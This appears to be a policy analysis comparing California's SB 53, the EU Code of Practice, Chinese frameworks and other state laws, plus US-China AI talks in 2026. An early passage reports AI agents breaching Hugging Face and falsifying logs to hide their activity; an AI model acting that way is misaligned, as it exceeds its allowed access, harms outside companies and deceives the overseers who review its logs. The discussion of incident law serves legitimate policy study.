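California's AI safety law sets a 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to the policy institute Brookings in *What is California's AI safety law*. The Code also allows up to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, but only five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

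The July breach of Hugging Face may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53's definitions. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody reported either. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The breach could still qualify if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, so a lawyer could argue that the breach qualified. But a law on frontier AI incidents ought to cover agents attacking another company whether or not they also deceived their developer.

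California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident and, for large developers, failing to follow their own frameworks. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine under the EU's AI Act would be $1.5 billion. California's fine is so small for such a company that the bad publicity from a lawsuit may well deter it more.

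### A company's own standard and an outside standard

The duty to follow a published framework makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but no stronger. Suppose company A promises to release a model only if its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with weapons, and company B promises 80%. A's safeguards block 97% and B's block 85%, and both companies release their models. A has broken its framework and B has not, even though B's safeguards let through five times the share of dangerous requests that A's do.

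A precise promise now carries a legal risk that a vague one doesn't. A legal department that notices this will advise its company to promise less, or to replace numbers with words such as "appropriate". Publication discourages this, because journalists and customers can compare the two documents.

SB 1047 would have set an external standard by barring developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. A court could have disagreed with the company about what was reasonable, so Company B couldn't have defended itself by pointing out that it had promised only 80%.

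The EU's arrangement is in between. A signatory picks its own tiers and criteria, but Article 55 separately requires it to reduce systemic risk, so the Commission could tell company B that 80% isn't good enough. It is less certain that the Commission would do so, because it would need staff who understood the model well enough to win an argument with its developers, and the Act gives no figure for them to rely on.

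There are good reasons for the law to start with companies' own standards. Tests of frontier models become outdated quickly. If a legislature had required a particular hacking benchmark in 2024, the law would now require a test that no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Developers also know the most about what their models can do. The drawback is that the law can't correct a company that sincerely misjudges how much risk is tolerable.

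A company can also lower its own standard. SB 53 requires the company to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but doesn't limit what the company may change, so a rewrite as extensive as Anthropic's version 3.0 would be lawful. A company can also put its strictest promises in a separate document from the one it writes to meet legal requirements. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements. A stopping clause in the Preparedness Framework is enforceable in California only to the extent that the Frontier Governance Framework adopts it.

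### The first year of SB 53

In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examined California's SB 53 a year after it passed. They defend the law's design as an answer to an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while officials gain some power to check their claims.

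On this view, the law mainly produces information. That makes its weak penalties easier to accept, but it also makes the quality of what companies disclose more important. Singer and colleagues think that several early decisions will shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The required level of detail matters most here. If California accepts a framework that includes a threshold but no method for measuring it, every later check on whether the company followed its framework will fail.

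They also want the state to develop more capable evaluators, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. All three requests address gaps in verification, so after a year the "trust" part of the design was further along than the verification part.

The people who wrote the report know the law well, and after finishing the work some moved to organisations with an interest in it. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, one adviser works at OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. The field is small, so California may have trouble finding evaluators with no ties to the companies they evaluate.

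### New York, Illinois and Washington

In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, though it kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than SB 53's. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

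Singer and colleagues count Illinois as the other state with a framework inspired by California's. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which address one weakness of California's SB 53. An auditor who can read internal records might discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, which the public could not learn from the published framework. But an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own framework would still have to pass a company that follows a weak one.

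At the federal level, the main document is the accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. It mostly concerns how a company organises itself, so a signatory could put all of these measures in place without deciding what level of risk would stop a release.

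Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by the end of November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027. Her party won both chambers in the November elections, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), but the new members take their seats only in January, and Trump could veto what they pass. A more modest federal law could build on the state laws or override them. If it overrode them, the companies' frameworks would lose the only American enforcement they have.

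### The four schemes side by side

A comparison of the Chinese documents with the EU Code and SB 53 has to distinguish recommendations from enforceable requirements.

| | Shanghai framework | TC260's version 3.0 | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks; red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion and loss of control | A very wide range, from agents and self-improvement to ideology and carbon emissions | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the company identifies | Catastrophes with over 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control |
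| Who sets thresholds | The framework proposes red lines, and assessors apply them | Regulators adapt general risk levels to their industries | The company, in advance and with reasons | The company |
| Method of analysis | Deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability | Setting, intelligence and scale of use | Scenarios, model evaluations and risk estimates | The company's choice, which it must describe |
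| Duty to stop | Suspension in the red zone | None tied to a capability | Proceed only if systemic risks are acceptable | None, apart from any rule in the company's own framework |
| Outside checks | Evaluators without legal powers | Proposed third-party checks and inspections | The AI Office, and independent evaluators in many cases | State officials receive summaries and incident reports |
| Penalties | None | None of its own | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation |

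Of the four frameworks, only the EU Code combines a duty to stop with a regulator that can enforce it. The Shanghai framework has the clearest stopping rule, but that rule is the hardest to enforce.

### Whether the frameworks could recognise one another

A developer that sells the same model in Paris, San Francisco and Shanghai would like to assess it once. Mutual recognition would allow this, because a regulator in one place would accept work done under another's rules. That work could be the framework document, the test results, or the decision that a model is safe enough to release.

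Accepting the same document in both jurisdictions is the easiest option. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already covers both California and the EU, and METR's sample could be a starting point for other companies. SB 53 also has a limited recognition clause, which allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal standard for incident reports. A company that complies with that standard doesn't have to report separately under California's rules.

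Shared standards would help regulators understand frameworks from other jurisdictions. California asks companies how they draw on international standards, and the Shanghai framework takes its analytical methods from ISO/IEC 31010, so a California official should be able to follow an event tree drawn up in Shanghai. However, the same term can have different meanings. In the EU, "systemic risk" covers severe dangers from a powerful model, including help with a biological weapon. The Shanghai framework classes that danger as misuse and uses "systemic" for a separate category, so a regulator familiar with the EU term could look for the biological tests in the wrong chapter.

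Differences between the risk lists cause a bigger problem. The EU and Shanghai schemes both cover manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't treat as a catastrophic risk in itself. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 without testing whether its model can change people's opinions on a large scale. The EU could recognise the company's other work and ask for that test. TC260's list is so wide that recognition would have to be limited to certain risks. It includes risks to Chinese state ideology, and no European regulator will certify that a model is free of those.

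Test results can be compared only if the test conditions match. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory gave each model one attempt at each hacking problem, while Meta's screening test allows up to ten, so the same model could appear mediocre at hacking in one report and very good in the other. Agreeing on the number of attempts, the tools a model may use and the state of its safeguards would therefore be more useful than agreeing on a common pass mark.

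Secrecy makes it difficult for foreign regulators to check a company's safety claims. California exempts incident reports from its public records laws and publishes only an anonymised summary each year. The EU's AI Office receives far more detail than the public does. A foreign regulator who sees only "the risk is acceptable" has to trust both the company and the agency that read the evidence. There are good reasons for the secrecy, since a full report on a model's biological abilities might help someone misuse them, and a list of the attacks that beat a company's filters would help even more. Test results shared between the United States and China can also reveal how far ahead a company is or what a model can do to the other side's networks.

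The final decision on whether a model is acceptable is the hardest for other jurisdictions to recognise. The same model might be acceptable in one country and not in another, because countries differ in their defences and in how much risk their governments will tolerate for the sake of growth. Europe and California could plausibly accept each other's documents and some of each other's tests, especially because the same few companies are involved. Neither has much reason yet to accept a company's claim that it follows the Shanghai framework, because the framework is not legally binding in China.

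### What the US-China talks took up

China and the United States began with a much smaller goal. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

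The United States and China used different names for their dialogue. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless as long as both mean AI in general, but an official who took "super intelligence" literally might think the channel was only for systems much more capable than people.

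The Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the announcement also left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a foreign company's servers but did little damage would justify using the channel under Triolo's trigger, but might not under Chan's.

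Bessent wanted the next round to go further, and said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That exchange is the part of the talks closest to the frameworks, and comparing methods wouldn't require either government to reveal its companies' results. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the round was set for 27 November.

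After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. The agreement concerns how armies use AI, whereas the frameworks concern what a developer may build and release. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but that there was no major breakthrough.

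Trump's position is unclear. He said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But in Shenzhen he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Given that objection, he might accept a shared list of tests but probably not a shared red line. His administration had further restricted China's access to AI chips that same week, which gave Chinese officials another reason to suspect that the United States talks about safety to keep its lead.

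In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that an incident channel between China and the United States is a good first step but works only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The frameworks try to answer that question, but it is much harder to negotiate than an incident channel because neither national government has yet imposed such a duty at home based on dangerous capabilities.

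Incident reports may be the more practical place to start. Triolo thinks both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and could then agree on a threshold for informing each other. California, which avoided strict limits, already has such a rule, though its definition of an incident may be too narrow. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked institute for AI strategy in China, rejected the American executives' calls for a slowdown. But he also proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.
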